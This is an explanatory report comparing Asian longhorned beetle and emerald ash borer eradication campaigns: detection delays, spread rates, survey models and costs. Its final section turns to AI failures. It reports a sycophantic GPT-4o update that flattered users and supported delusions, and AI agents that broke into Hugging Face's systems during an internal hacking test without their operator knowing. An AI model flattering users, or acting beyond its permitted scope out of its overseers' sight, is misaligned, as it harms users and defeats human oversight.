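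The quarantine grew to 285 km², nearly 16 times the area of the original circle. At Chicago's rough cost per square kilometre ($38 million for 90 km²), the Worcester programme would cost about $120 million. The true cost is probably higher, since the programme has run for 18 years and had far more infested trees to remove than Chicago.

### Into the maple woods

Worcester was the first semi-rural place in the United States where the beetle established itself, and it spread from there into forest. Dodds, Hull-Sanders and colleagues (2013), in *Colonization of Three Maple Species by Asian Longhorned Beetle*, examined two infested woods. In a 5-hectare wood dominated by red maple, the beetle had attacked about 63% of the maples. In a 10-hectare wood in Boylston, it had attacked about 14%.

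The team felled 33 infested maples in each wood, cut the trunks into one-metre logs and counted the egg pits, larvae and exit holes. Beetles had emerged from more than half of the red maples but from fewer than one in five of the sugar and Norway maples. In Boylston the team cut up 29 more trees with old-looking damage and counted the growth rings over the scars. The oldest attack dated from 2006, four years before surveyors found the beetle there. The team saw no tree deaths in either wood that it could attribute to the beetle, so a forester looking for dying maples would have missed both infestations.

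*Description of an establishment event by the invasive Asian longhorned beetle*, by Hull-Sanders, Pepper and colleagues, traces how a smaller colony nearby got started. The team mapped 527 trees in 0.29 hectares of suburban wetland, 71 of them infested red maples. Tree rings showed that the beetles had started in one or two maples and then moved to those with thicker trunks, rather than to the nearest ones. Some had probably flown about 1,400 m away before they used up the first trees. In Sawyer and Panagakos's account of New Jersey, by contrast, beetles mostly stayed put until food ran short or they became crowded. If beetles leave early, a crew that finds a small young colony can't assume it has found all the beetles.

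### Clermont County, Ohio

The Ohio outbreak was discovered in June 2011 in Tate Township, a rural area about 48 km east of Cincinnati. In *Tracking the push towards extinction*, Trotter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) assume that the first tree became infested ten years earlier, which they say agrees with tree-ring work by APHIS. They reconstructed the beetle's spread by linking each infested tree to a probable source. The Ohio reconstruction has 21,690 links, which implies about as many infested trees as in Worcester. According to the Highland County Press' *Asian Longhorned Beetle quarantine area reduced in Clermont County*, crews had removed 118,233 trees by the time officials shrank the quarantine in 2025. That works out to between four and five healthy-looking trees removed for each infested one.

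Two smaller colonies in the same county were eradicated. Monroe Township's was found in August 2011, and APHIS's *USDA Declares Monroe Township Ohio Free of the Asian Longhorned Beetle* (2018) announced its eradication after seven years. Stonelick Township's ended a few months earlier. iHeart's *USDA Declares a Portion of Clermont County Ohio Free of the ALB* (2018), a reprint of the department's announcement, reports that crews gave 8,788 high-risk trees a final insecticide treatment in May 2015 and finished surveying in January 2018. The department credited early reporting by the public, though it was judging its own programme. Both colonies shared a county, and presumably crews and methods, with Tate Township, most of which is still under quarantine. The comparison supports finding colonies while they are small, but it does not show how old either colony was.

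### Charleston County, South Carolina

In May 2020 somebody found one adult beetle on a porch in Hollywood, South Carolina, near Charleston. Coyle, Trotter and colleagues (2021), in *First Recorded Asian Longhorned Beetle (Coleoptera: Cerambycidae) Infestation in the Southern United States*, report that the infestation was at least seven years old, based on tree rings. By January 2021 surveyors had found more than 4,000 infested trees, 98% of them maples, and the state was regulating 188 km². Trotter and colleagues' later reconstruction has 7,652 links, so the number of known infested trees had probably almost doubled by 2023.

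Many of the infested trees stand in swamps, where bucket trucks can't enter and climbers and ground crews have to move through standing water among venomous snakes and, in places, alligators. Felling there is more dangerous, and the ground may be too wet for the machines that chip or remove the wood. Coyle and colleagues say crews may need other ways of eradicating the beetle there.

The beetle may also breed faster in South Carolina, where early tree-ring work suggests that it develops in less than a year. Further north it often needs two years or more, partly because cold winters slow the larvae.

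Genetic tests matched the South Carolina beetles to those in Ohio. The middle of the infestation contains a railway and an RV park, and many of the area's holidaymakers come from the Midwest, so a traveller could have brought infested wood. Both populations could instead have come from the same part of China, since the ports of Charleston and Savannah are within 145 km of the infestation. If the beetles came from Ohio, they left by about 2013, possibly before anyone in Ohio knew about the outbreak there. In that case, the late discovery in Ohio would have helped cause the South Carolina outbreak.

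### Kent, where the outbreak stayed small

A stone importer used a yard at Paddock Wood for at least 12 years, until 2010, and stored the wooden crates from its shipments there. In 2007 an amateur entomologist reported a longhorned beetle about half a kilometre away, but nobody could verify it. In October 2009 someone caught an adult in a garden beside the yard. The Forestry Commission, which manages forests in Great Britain, then searched the area and found no infested trees in 2009, 2010 or 2011.

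In February 2012, in what was to be the final year of the survey, scientists found larvae in a willow across the road from the garden. The worst-infested tree was a sycamore with 498 exit holes, 89% of all the holes in the outbreak. Inspectors had missed it in earlier surveys because ivy covered the trunk.

Wood samples dated the start of the outbreak to 2001 or 2002, so the beetle had been there for 10 or 11 years by 2012. It had spread only about 230 m to the north and 110 m to the south, mostly along two lines of trees beside a main road. Between April and August 2012, contractors felled 2,133 trees within 100 m of the infested ones, and inspectors examined the wood before crews burned it. Inspectors had spotted 24 of the 66 infested trees from the ground before felling. They found the other 42 only afterwards, so felling just the trees known to be infested would have left almost two-thirds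 of the infested trees standing.

Inspectors searched for seven more years, and climbers checked the trees 100 to 300 m away three times. They found nothing. The government declared the beetle eradicated in 2019. The campaign cost about £1.9 million, or nearly £29,000 for each infested tree.

The Kent outbreak probably stayed small because of the weather. The beetle is most active at 28 to 32 °C, which is rare in England, and each generation in Kent took two to three years. Sycamore, the tree it bred in best, was also fairly scarce nearby. As a result, so few trees needed clearing that felling every host was practical. Trotter and colleagues make the same point about Boston, where surveyors found only a handful of infested trees in 2010. According to Nursery Management's *ALB eradicated from Boston*, APHIS declared that outbreak over after three years of clean surveys.

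### Age and size compared

If an outbreak starts with one infested tree and reaches *N* trees after *t* years, the number has multiplied on average by

*g* = *N*^(1/*t*)

each year. The table applies this to the six outbreaks.

| Outbreak | Found | Detection delay | Infested trees | Growth per year | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 1998 | 3–6 years | 1,551 | 3.4–11.6 | Eradicated 2008 |
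| Carteret area | 2004 | 7 years | 616 | 2.5 | Eradicated 2013 |
| Worcester | 2008 | 9–10 years | 22,766 by 2011 | 2.7–3.0 | Quarantined |
| Clermont County | 2011 | about 10 years | about 21,700 | 2.7 | Partly released |
| Charleston County | 2020 | at least 7 years | about 7,650 | 2.4–3.6 | Quarantined |
| Kent | 2012 | 10–11 years | 66 | 1.5 | Eradicated 2019 |

The growth figures are rough because the counts include trees infested after the beetle was discovered, and because an outbreak that began with several infested crates would have needed less growth to reach the same size. The Charleston range assumes the outbreak was seven to ten years old. The top of Chicago's range is implausibly high, which suggests the beetle went undetected there for closer to six years than three.

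At 2.7-fold growth a year, Worcester would have had about 140 infested trees after five years and about 1,000 after seven, close to the numbers crews dealt with in New Jersey. This supports the claim that early discovery saved Chicago and New Jersey. But Kent's beetles had as long to spread as Worcester's and infested fewer than one three-hundredth as many trees. A ten-year delay did so much damage in Massachusetts and Ohio because the summers were warm enough for the beetles and maples were plentiful.

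### Mapping the risk that remains

Felling every host tree within a few hundred metres of each find would have meant clearing much of the countryside around Worcester and Bethel, the village in the middle of Tate Township. The American programmes instead inspect the trees, remove the infested ones they find and return later to check again. Officials then have to judge how likely beetles are to remain where surveyors have found none.

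Trotter and colleagues built a mapping tool called the Asian Longhorned Beetle Hazard Management and Monitoring tool. It divides a square of land 40 km across into 160,000 one-hectare plots and estimates the chance that each one contains at least one infested tree.

The tool links every known infested tree to the tree its beetles probably came from, which shows how far and in which direction beetles tend to move locally. It also estimates when each tree became infested. A tree with egg pits but no exit holes counts as infested in the year surveyors found it. The infestation counts as two years old if the tree has 1 to 10 holes, four if it has 11 to 100, and eight if it has more than 100. The tool assumes that trees with more holes send out more females, from 0.31 for a tree with only pits to 134 for one with more than 100 holes. From these numbers it calculates *p*, the chance that beetles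 reached a given hectare in a given year.

If *r* is the risk left over from the previous year, the chance that the hectare is infested before this year's surveys is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

A survey then reduces it to *PS*, where *S* is the chance that the surveyors miss the infestation. The tool sets *S* at 0.7 for ground inspectors, 0.3 for climbers and 0.001 for felling every host tree. It lowers the ground figure by 0.05 for each year since the previous survey, because the damage is easier to see as it accumulates.

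Suppose a hectare starts the year with a leftover risk of 6% and a 5% chance of new arrivals, for a combined risk of 10.7%. A ground survey four years after the last one halves that to about 5.4%, and climbers reduce it to 1.6%. Without new arrivals or the adjustment for time, it would take 13 ground surveys or four climbing surveys to cut the risk by 99%. Surveying millions of trees once can take several years, so a large outbreak can take decades to eradicate.

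Adding up the risks of all the hectares gives an index for the whole outbreak. Trotter and colleagues use it only for comparison, but a sum of probabilities is also an expected count, so the index estimates how many hectares are infested. In all three places it peaked in the year of discovery, at about 1,200 in Ohio, 1,500 in Massachusetts and more than 2,000 in South Carolina. By 2023 it had fallen substantially in Ohio and Massachusetts but barely in South Carolina, where crews had been surveying for only three years. The area with at least some risk had hardly shrunk in any of them.

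The tool may overstate the value of repeat surveys. It treats each one as an independent chance to find the beetle, but the ivy in Kent hid the same tree three years in a row. Multiplying *P* by *S* also understates the risk for a hectare where surveyors found nothing, because it gives the average over many surveyed hectares, including those where crews found and removed beetles. Bayes' rule gives the higher figure of *PS*/(1 − *P* + *PS*). With a starting risk of 50% and one ground survey, the remaining risk is 41% rather than 35%. The assumed success rate for ground surveys looks reasonable, since inspectors in Kent recognised 36% of the infested trees.

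### The American programmes in 2026

Four American programmes are still working to eradicate the beetle, including the one on Long Island, New York, which grew out of the 1996 discovery. APHIS (2026) lists South Carolina as the latest state where the beetle was found, in 2020. The United States still classifies the beetle as "not widely distributed and under official control", according to *Anoplophora glabripennis (Asian Longhorned Beetle)* (2025), a notice from the IPPC, which oversees international plant health rules.

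| Area | Earlier quarantine | Quarantine in August 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worcester County, Massachusetts | 110 sq mi | 97.7 sq mi (253 km²) | Town of Holden released, July 2025 |
| Nassau and Suffolk Counties, New York | 53 sq mi in 2021 | At most about 46 sq mi (118 km²) | 7.4 sq mi released, July 2026 |
| Clermont County, Ohio | 62 sq mi | About 38 sq mi (98 km²) | About 4,000 acres released, August 2026 |
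| Charleston and Dorchester Counties, South Carolina | 73 sq mi in 2021 | About 73 sq mi (188 km²) | No release yet |

The New York and Ohio figures are earlier totals minus recent releases. The New York figure is an upper limit because APHIS also released some land there in 2024. For Ohio, Bay News 9's *Ohio Department of Agriculture reduces Asian Longhorned Beetle quarantine area* (2025) gives the area as 44 square miles after the previous release, and Ohio's Country Journal's *ODA releasing approximately 4,000 acres from Asian Longhorn Beetle Quarantine* (2026) reports the latest release. South Carolina's figure is the area the state set in 2021. APHIS's *Asian Longhorned Beetle Quarantined Areas* (2026), updated on 12 August, still includes parts of Hollywood, Ravenel and Charleston.

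GBH's *Bye bye beetle* (2025) described Massachusetts as close to eradicating the beetle, although 89% of its quarantine remained in force. Officials release land only after a final clean survey, so the quarantine shrinks long after most of the beetles have gone. APHIS's programme page, *Asian Longhorned Beetle*, sets a minimum of four years between the first find and the end of the last survey cycle. The large outbreaks have taken much longer, and crews are still working on Long Island 30 years after the New York discovery.

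Money and staff affect the pace of eradication because most of the work is inspecting trees. Trotter and colleagues list staffing changes and the COVID-19 pandemic among the causes of uneven survey progress. APHIS's July 2026 order names an acting national policy manager as the contact but gives no budget or staffing figures, so readers cannot tell from it whether the programmes have enough people to finish.

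### Alike in delay, different in spread

The discoveries of the Worcester and Detroit outbreaks had a lot in common. In both places the insect had been present for about a decade, and officials at first underestimated the outbreak's age by several years. Someone had also seen evidence years earlier without recognising it: a beetle in a company's collection in Worcester, and exit holes in nursery trees in Michigan. Infested trees could look healthy in both places.

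The longhorned beetle spread over a much smaller area than the ash borer. By the end of 2011, about 13 years after it began breeding in Worcester, it occupied roughly 225 km², if the infested area is treated as an ellipse. Surveyors had mapped the ash borer across 6,500 km² by 2003, after about a decade. The four American quarantines for the longhorned beetle in 2026 cover at most 255 square miles (660 km²) in total, about a tenth of the ash borer's area in 2003.

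The longhorned beetle has stayed local partly because most adults settle near the tree they came from, and beetles attack the same tree for years. Cheryl Nelson, a forester with Michigan's Department of Natural Resources, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan DNR encouraging residents to keep an eye out for invasive beetle* (2026) that weak flight keeps the beetles in a tight circle, so crews can remove the infested trees and a buffer around them. The department also said chemical control is not viable. That is true for infested trees but too broad for healthy ones, which crews in Chicago and Stonelick protected with insecticide.

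The felling must have helped too, by removing the trees that produced the most beetles. Nobody has left an American outbreak alone, so it is hard to separate the effect of felling from that of the beetle's habits. But nobody was controlling the beetle in the ten years before each discovery, and it still spread much less than the ash borer did.

The longhorned beetle flies slowly, but people can still spread it by moving wood. Texas confirmed the ash borer in three more counties in June 2026, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas considers wood quarantines after invasive pest found in 3 new counties* (2026), while the longhorned beetle's quarantines cover parts of only six counties nationwide. If the South Carolina beetles did come from Ohio, though, somebody carried them several hundred kilometres, and nobody noticed for at least seven years. Trees that the longhorned beetle can attack make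 up about 30% of the standing forest in the eastern United States, so it would have plenty of hosts if people carried it to more places.

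## What decided the outcomes: delay, visibility, speed of spread or means of killing

The emerald ash borer and the Asian longhorned beetle both went unnoticed for years, and crews fought both mainly by felling trees, but only the campaigns against the longhorned beetle succeeded. The difference could be due to how long each outbreak went undetected, how easily people could see the insect, how fast it spread or how well crews could kill it.

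| Outbreak | Detection delay | Known size | Outward speed (km a year) | What crews did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ash borer** | | | | | |
| Detroit | 8–10 years | 6,500 km² by 2003 | 4–5 | Left the core, felled ash at outlying colonies | Still spreading |
| Chatham, Ontario | About 3–4 years | 94 infested sites | – | Felled ash within 500 m | Failed |
| Maryland | Months | One nursery shipment | – | Destroyed traced trees, felled nearby ash | Failed |
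| **Longhorned beetle** | | | | | |
| Jersey City | 3–5 years | 113 trees | 0.02–0.04 | Felled infested trees and nearby hosts | Eradicated 2008 |
| Chicago | 3–6 years | 1,551 trees | – | Felled infested trees, treated hosts with insecticide | Eradicated 2008 |
| Toronto | 6–7 years | 662 trees | – | Felled hosts within 400 m | Eradicated 2013 |
| Carteret area | 7 years | 616 trees | 0.3 | Felled hosts within 400 m, treated others | Eradicated 2013 |
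| Kent | 10–11 years | 66 trees | 0.02 | Felled hosts within 100 m | Eradicated 2019 |
| Charleston County | At least 7 years | About 7,650 trees | – | Repeated surveys and felling | Quarantined |
| Worcester | 9–10 years | 22,766 trees by 2011 | 0.7 | Repeated surveys and felling | Quarantined |
| Clermont County | About 10 years | About 21,700 trees | – | Repeated surveys and felling | Partly released |
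| New York | About 10 years | 6,262 trees by 2008 | – | Felling and insecticide | Partly released |

The speed of spread is the radius of a circle with the same area as the infestation, divided by the number of years since the beetle began to breed. For Carteret and Kent, the greatest distance the beetle had spread replaces the radius. The New York count comes from Haack and colleagues.

### What the eradication database records

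Liebhold and Kean took their counts from the Global Eradication and Response Database, a worldwide record of attempts to eradicate pests. They count 1 success and 26 failures for the ash borer, and 10 successes, no failures and 12 programmes with an unknown outcome for the Asian longhorned beetle. (Their table swaps the English names of the Asian and citrus longhorned beetles, so these counts follow the Latin names.) Crews searched for both insects by eye, so the search method alone cannot explain the difference in outcomes.

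The 12 unknown outcomes make the longhorned beetle's record look better than it is. Many are probably programmes still in progress, such as New York's, which began in 1996 and has not been declared a success or a failure. A programme is not recorded as a failure while it continues. But some of the 12 may be successes that officials had not yet declared. In Kent, surveys were still going on when Liebhold and Kean consulted the database in early 2018, and the government declared success a year later. Even if all 12 had failed, the longhorned beetle's success rate would be 10 in 22, or 45%, compared with 4% for the ash borer.

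The ash borer's 27 eradication attempts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all date from 2003 to 2005. Crews were attacking outlying colonies of one growing infestation, and the database lists felling as their only method. The longhorned beetle's 22 programmes date from 1997 to 2014 and cover nine countries, and some also used insecticide. The ash borer's 26 failures are closer to one plan failing repeatedly than to 26 independent tests. There is no comparable record of attempts with later tools.

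Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, used an earlier version of the same database. It covered 672 programmes against 130 species of insects and other arthropods; 395 of the programmes had succeeded and 110 had failed. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Five factors predicted the outcome: the size of the infested area, how detectable the species was, how people first detected it, how many kinds of host it attacked and how it fed.

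Both beetles feed under bark or in wood, so feeding habits do not explain why their outcomes differed. Insects that feed this way had the worst record, with odds of eradication 14.6 times lower than those of insects that eat leaves or fruit. The two beetles do differ in how many kinds of trees they attack. The odds of eradication were 6.2 times as high for species with many hosts as for more specialised ones, which fits the longhorned beetle's better record. But Tobin and colleagues suspect that this result reflects the gypsy moth and two fruit flies, which governments often target aggressively. A wide diet probably did not make the longhorned beetle easier to remove, since it gave crews more trees to check.

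### Delay

Among the longhorned beetle outbreaks, detection delay predicts the result fairly well. Crews eradicated all four outbreaks discovered within about seven years. Of the four that went undetected for nine years or more, three are still under quarantine. The exception is Kent, where cool summers held the beetle back.

Delay does not explain the failures against the ash borer's outlying colonies. In Maryland, officials discovered the infested nursery trees within months and still failed to eradicate the beetle. A similar incident with the citrus longhorned beetle, a close relative of the Asian species, ended better. Haack and colleagues report that three live adults turned up in 2001 at a nursery near Tukwila, Washington, among 369 bonsai trees from South Korea. The trees had eight exit holes, so five more adults had probably flown away. Crews destroyed the bonsai, felled more than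 1,000 host trees within 200 m and treated another 1,500 with insecticide out to 400 m. Annual surveys through 2006 never found the beetle outside the nursery. The programme cost about $2.2 million.

Washington had an advantage in this comparison, because at most a few beetles escaped there and they might have died out anyway, whereas in Maryland some of the infested trees had gone on to Virginia. Still, the comparison shows that officials can discover two nursery shipments at about the same stage and get opposite results.

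Statistical work on delay is inconclusive. Tobin and colleagues summarise two analyses by Pluess and colleagues. Reaction time had no significant effect on success in an analysis of 136 campaigns, but it was an important factor in a classification tree of 173 campaigns. The eradication database cannot settle this because it records detection dates but not arrival dates.

### Visibility

Tobin and colleagues generally rated a species as highly detectable if there was a sensitive tool for monitoring it, such as a trap baited with its pheromone. Programmes against these species had 8.1 times the odds of success of programmes against hard-to-detect species. If a hard-to-detect species had a 50% chance of eradication, an easily detected one would have an 89% chance.

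The gypsy moth's history supports this. Massachusetts tried to eradicate the moth in the 1890s and gave up in 1900. People knew at the time that females attract males by scent, but nobody could synthesise the pheromone. Since 1970, campaigns using traps baited with synthetic pheromone have mostly succeeded. Some of the improvement comes from better treatments. Modern campaigns also attack small new colonies, whereas by the 1890s the moth had been in Massachusetts for more than 20 years. But the species is the same, so its biology cannot explain the change.

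Neither beetle has a lure like this, so detection depends on what people can see. Haack and colleagues found that the public was first to report every longhorned beetle infestation discovered in Europe and North America through 2008. In most of the surviving accounts, someone noticed an adult beetle on a truck, in a yard or in a garden. The adult ash borer is much smaller, and the first sign people noticed around Detroit was dying trees. People can notice the longhorned beetle by chance before it has killed many trees.

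The public took three to eleven years to notice the outbreaks in the table. Still, Tobin and colleagues found that the odds of success were 5.9 times as high for programmes that began with a passive detection, such as a report from the public, as for those that began with a search of hosts or high-risk sites. Programmes that began with targeted traps did better than either. But the difference between detection methods disappeared when the researchers excluded the gypsy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly.

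The ash borer may also have shaped these results, since it accounts for 25 of the programmes that Tobin and colleagues analysed. If nearly all of those failed, as Liebhold and Kean's later count suggests, they made up more than a fifth of all the failures and lowered the success rates for wood borers, specialised feeders and pests that are hard to detect. Tobin and colleagues repeated the analysis without the two species that had the most programmes, but they do not report a version without the ash borer. Using their results to explain the ash borer's failures is therefore partly circular.

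Visibility probably mattered most after discovery, when crews had to find every infested tree. Climbers looking for the longhorned beetle miss about 30% of infested trees in each survey, according to the estimate Trotter and colleagues use. If a neighbourhood had 20 infested trees, three surveys would leave about 0.5 undetected on average (20 × 0.3³). If inspectors looking for the ash borer recognised only one infested tree in ten, about 15 would remain undetected (20 × 0.9³). The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but officials knew by 2003 that visual surveys missed most lightly infested ash.

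Felling healthy-looking trees around each find can make up for poor visibility, because it removes infested trees that nobody recognised. This worked in Kent. The American crews who cut every ash within half a mile (800 m) of a find still failed, although they cleared a wider circle than the crews in Kent, Toronto or Carteret. New ash borer attacks occur up to about 650 m from the parent tree, so a colony three or four generations old could extend about 2 km from its first tree. An 800 m circle around the trees that inspectors recognised would miss the colony's edges. Longhorned beetles in Carteret had also moved about 2 km, but surveyors could find the outer infested trees and centre new circles on them.

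### Speed of spread

In the summer of 2000, Smith, Tobin and colleagues marked 39,960 adult longhorned beetles and released them at one point in Gansu, in north central China (*Dispersal and Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Asian Longhorned Beetle*, 2004). They then shook trees along eight lines running out from that point and recaptured 395 beetles. A curve fitted to the recaptures put 98% of them within 920 m of the release point. The median beetle had moved about 30 m a day.

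The 98% figure is probably too high. The team left the most distant sampling points out of the curve. It had added them partway through, after catching beetles at the edge of the original grid, and caught beetles there up to 2,600 m away. Of 125 recaptured females carrying eggs, 14% were more than 1,080 m from the release point, and those females alone make up about 4% of all recaptures. The team also searched a similar number of trees at each distance, although a ring 1,000 m out is ten times as long as one 100 m out. It therefore missed a larger share of the beetles that flew far. In two earlier mark-recapture studies in China, researchers searched only as far as 280 m and 600 m, and both teams caught beetles at their outermost points.

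Eight of the egg-carrying females had flown more than 2,000 m, and they carried 45 eggs between them. At the time, APHIS's intensive surveys extended half a mile (about 800 m) from an infested tree. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the eggs would have produced new colonies, and they note that colonies from such flights might die out because they are so small.

In *Quantifying Dispersal of the Asian longhorned beetle*, Trotter and Hull-Sanders (2015) estimated how far the beetles moved in Worcester by linking infested trees to one another. They compared two sets of assumptions about how readily beetles leave a tree, and two versions of the tree records, one more complete than the other. The estimated distances depended more on the assumptions than on the records, so recording more infested trees would not settle how far the beetles fly.

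These studies do not show that individual ash borers fly much farther than longhorned beetles. Most new ash borer attacks in field studies are within a similar distance. The populations, however, spread at very different speeds. If an infestation spreads outward at a steady speed *v* for *t* years, its area is

*A* = π(*vt*)².

At 0.5 km a year, halfway between the speeds in Carteret and Worcester, it covers about 79 km² after ten years. At 4 km a year it covers about 5,000 km². An eightfold difference in speed becomes a 64-fold difference in area. The same calculation with measured speeds gives:

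| Speed | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longhorned beetle, Carteret (0.32 km a year) | 3 km² | 8 km² | 32 km² |
| Longhorned beetle, Worcester (0.7 km a year) | 14 km² | 38 km² | 154 km² |
| Ash borer, Detroit, slow phase (3.84 km a year) | 417 km² | 1,160 km² | 4,630 km² |

At the speed of its slow phase, the ash borer would have spread as far in seven months as the longhorned beetle spread around Carteret in seven years. There was more time than that to discover it, because a few founding insects would have spread more slowly at first. But infested ash trees generally look healthy for several years, so dying trees could not have alerted anyone in time.

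Satellite colonies increase the area further. Suppose an infestation starts *s* new colonies a year, each spreading at speed *v*. A colony that starts in year *u* covers π*v*²(*t* − *u*)² by year *t*. Adding these areas together gives *s*π*v*²*t*³/3, so the total, including the main infestation, is

*A* = π*v*²*t*²(1 + *st*/3).

One new satellite colony every three years would make the infested area after ten years slightly more than double what it would be without satellites, whatever the speed of spread. So satellites matter for the longhorned beetle too. The formula ignores overlap, so it does not work for Detroit, where satellites soon merged with the main infestation.

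Siegert and colleagues estimated that, from 1997 to 2003, the edge of the dying area moved at 3.84 km a year for four years, then at 12.97 km a year for two years as colonies merged. At those rates, it would have reached 41 km from the centre and enclosed about 5,360 km². At the slower rate throughout, it would have reached 23 km and enclosed about 1,670 km². Two years of merging therefore made the area more than three times as large as it would otherwise have been.

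Speed of spread explains why officials could not clear the infestation around Detroit, but it explains the 26 failures elsewhere less well. Tobin and colleagues considered the typical speed of spread as a factor, but their analysis did not select it. A larger infested area reduced the odds of success modestly, by a factor of 1.3 for each tenfold increase. By that estimate, going from 32 km² to 4,630 km² would reduce an 80% chance of success only to about 69%. The real effect is probably stronger, because agencies seldom try to eradicate very large infestations, and the database includes only infestations they tried to eradicate. Still, the crews that failed against the ash borer were attacking outlying colonies, which were much smaller than the main infestation.

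Those ash borer colonies also had a large and growing source of new beetles nearby. Tobin and colleagues warn that eradication may not last if new beetles keep arriving. People kept moving ash wood out of Michigan, so a county that eliminated its colony could soon have had another. The longhorned beetle had no comparable source in North America, and agencies were trying to eradicate every known population.

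### Means of killing

Crews could kill both beetles by felling trees or using systemic insecticides. Insecticide was not necessary to eradicate the longhorned beetle, because crews in Toronto and Kent did so by felling alone. In Chicago, insecticide mainly spared healthy trees that crews would otherwise have felled. Although the database lists insecticide for the longhorned beetle but not for the ash borer, this does not show that insecticide decided the outcomes.

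Insecticide might have helped more against the ash borer's outlying colonies, because it kills larvae in trees that inspectors wrongly pass as healthy, but the attempts of 2003 to 2005 don't show whether it would have. Mississauga's injections show that treatment can keep individual ashes alive, but eradication would have required treating every ash throughout each colony, including parts nobody had mapped.

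Both species also have the disadvantage of being beetles. Tobin and colleagues found that 59.1% of completed programmes against beetles succeeded, compared with 86.8% of those against flies and 86.1% of those against moths and butterflies. Crews fighting flies and moths could release sterile males or fill the air with synthetic pheromone so that males could not find females. These methods work across a whole area without anyone having to find each infested plant, whereas felling depends on knowing which trees to cut. The ash borer's poor record therefore has more to do with finding infested trees than with killing the insects in them.

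### Paying for surveillance or for eradication

Surveillance costs money every year, but spending more on it lets officials discover an invasion while it is small and cheap to eradicate. Liebhold and Kean describe this as a trade-off between surveillance and eradication spending. In a simple model of this trade-off, one new outbreak starts every ten years, the pest spreads at 0.32 km a year, eradication costs $1 million per square kilometre, and the detection delay halves whenever the surveillance budget doubles. Apart from the speed, these figures are invented.

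| Surveillance per year | Detection delay | Cost of clearing one outbreak | Average total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 10 years | $32 million | $3.7 million |
| $1 million | 5 years | $8 million | $1.8 million |
| $2 million | 2.5 years | $2 million | $2.2 million |

The middle of the three budgets has the lowest total cost. Below it, late and expensive eradications make up most of the cost, and above it, the extra surveillance costs more than it saves. At the ash borer's speed of 3.84 km a year, an outbreak under the $1 million budget would cost about $1.2 billion to clear. The budget with the lowest total cost would then be about $6 million a year, and surveys would have to detect the beetle within ten months. No available survey could do that at any price, so the assumption that more money buys earlier detection does not hold for the ash borer.

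Actual costs rise less steeply with area. Tobin and colleagues had cost data for 141 programmes and fitted the line

log₁₀(cost) = −0.254 + 0.416 log₁₀(area),

with cost in millions of 2005 dollars and area in square kilometres. By this estimate, ten times the area costs about 2.6 times as much. But the line mostly reflects gypsy moths and fruit flies. For Chicago's quarantine of about 93 km² it predicts $3.7 million, about a tenth of the rough total of $38 million for that programme. Crews can spray a wood for gypsy moths from the air, but they have to inspect trees one by one for the longhorned beetle. Failed programmes also cost about as much as successful ones of the same size, so more money did not by itself buy success.

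The case for surveillance is strongest where traps can find a pest early, as they can with fruit flies, which come to lures. *Eradication of tephritid fruit fly pest populations*, a review of eradication campaigns, reports costs between $0.1 million and $240 million, with an average of about $12 million in 2012 dollars. It recommends investing in surveillance networks because the chance of success falls as the infested area grows.

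As an invasion grows, the best policy often changes from eradication to containment and finally to doing nothing. Containment can be worth paying for even if it only postpones the damage. At a discount rate of 4% a year, $100 million of damage ten years from now has a present value of about $68 million, so a ten-year delay is worth up to $32 million.

Since 1999, an American programme called Slow the Spread has set pheromone traps for the gypsy moth about 3 km apart across a band 100 km wide along the edge of the moth's range. When crews catch moths ahead of the main population, they treat that small area. Liebhold and Kean report that the programme has cut the rate of spread by more than half, for about $10 million a year. People carry the gypsy moth to distant places too, so long jumps do not rule out containment if crews can find the new colonies. Ontario had no comparable way of finding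 emerald ash borer colonies beyond its ash-free belt.

### Laws written before the beetle arrives

Drake, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *State lines and species divides*, examined invasive species laws in 21 eastern states through 2023. Ten states named the ash borer in a statute or regulation, and nine of them did so before the beetle was first recorded in the state or in the same year. Drake and colleagues attribute this unusually early action to the known speed and severity of the beetle's damage. They argue that legislators have difficulty keeping up with such a fast invasion, whereas the longhorned beetle spreads slowly enough for quarantines to work after its discovery.

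The study's evidence fits the argument but does not test it, because it covers which species the laws named and not how well the laws worked. The emerald ash borer has reached every state in the study except Florida and Mississippi, including all eleven whose laws did not name it and seven of the nine that acted early. The laws may still have slowed its arrival. A federal quarantine also covered infested areas until 2021, which gave states less reason to write their own rules, and the study left out policies that were not in states' legal codes.

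## How long recent AI failures went unnoticed

Companies that build AI systems have also discovered some of their failures late, though so far after days or months rather than years. These failures can often be dated more exactly than the beetle infestations, because companies log what their systems do, sometimes to the minute, whereas tree rings around Detroit gave a range of years. Users noticed one failure in 2025 within days. Staff discovered several others in 2026 only by searching old logs, in one case at least six months after the event.

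### A chatbot update that users noticed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

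OpenAI was monitoring the update that weekend, and users were complaining too. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports, before OpenAI withdrew the update, that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations, so many of them could notice it, even though OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

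Before the launch, some expert testers at OpenAI had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The model did well on the automated tests, though none of them measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI launched it and later called that the wrong decision. Unlike the Michigan nursery inspectors who saw the ash borer's exit holes, OpenAI's testers told the people deciding on the launch what they had noticed.

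OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it could not withdraw advice that people had already acted on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of hacking ability and did not know they were doing this.

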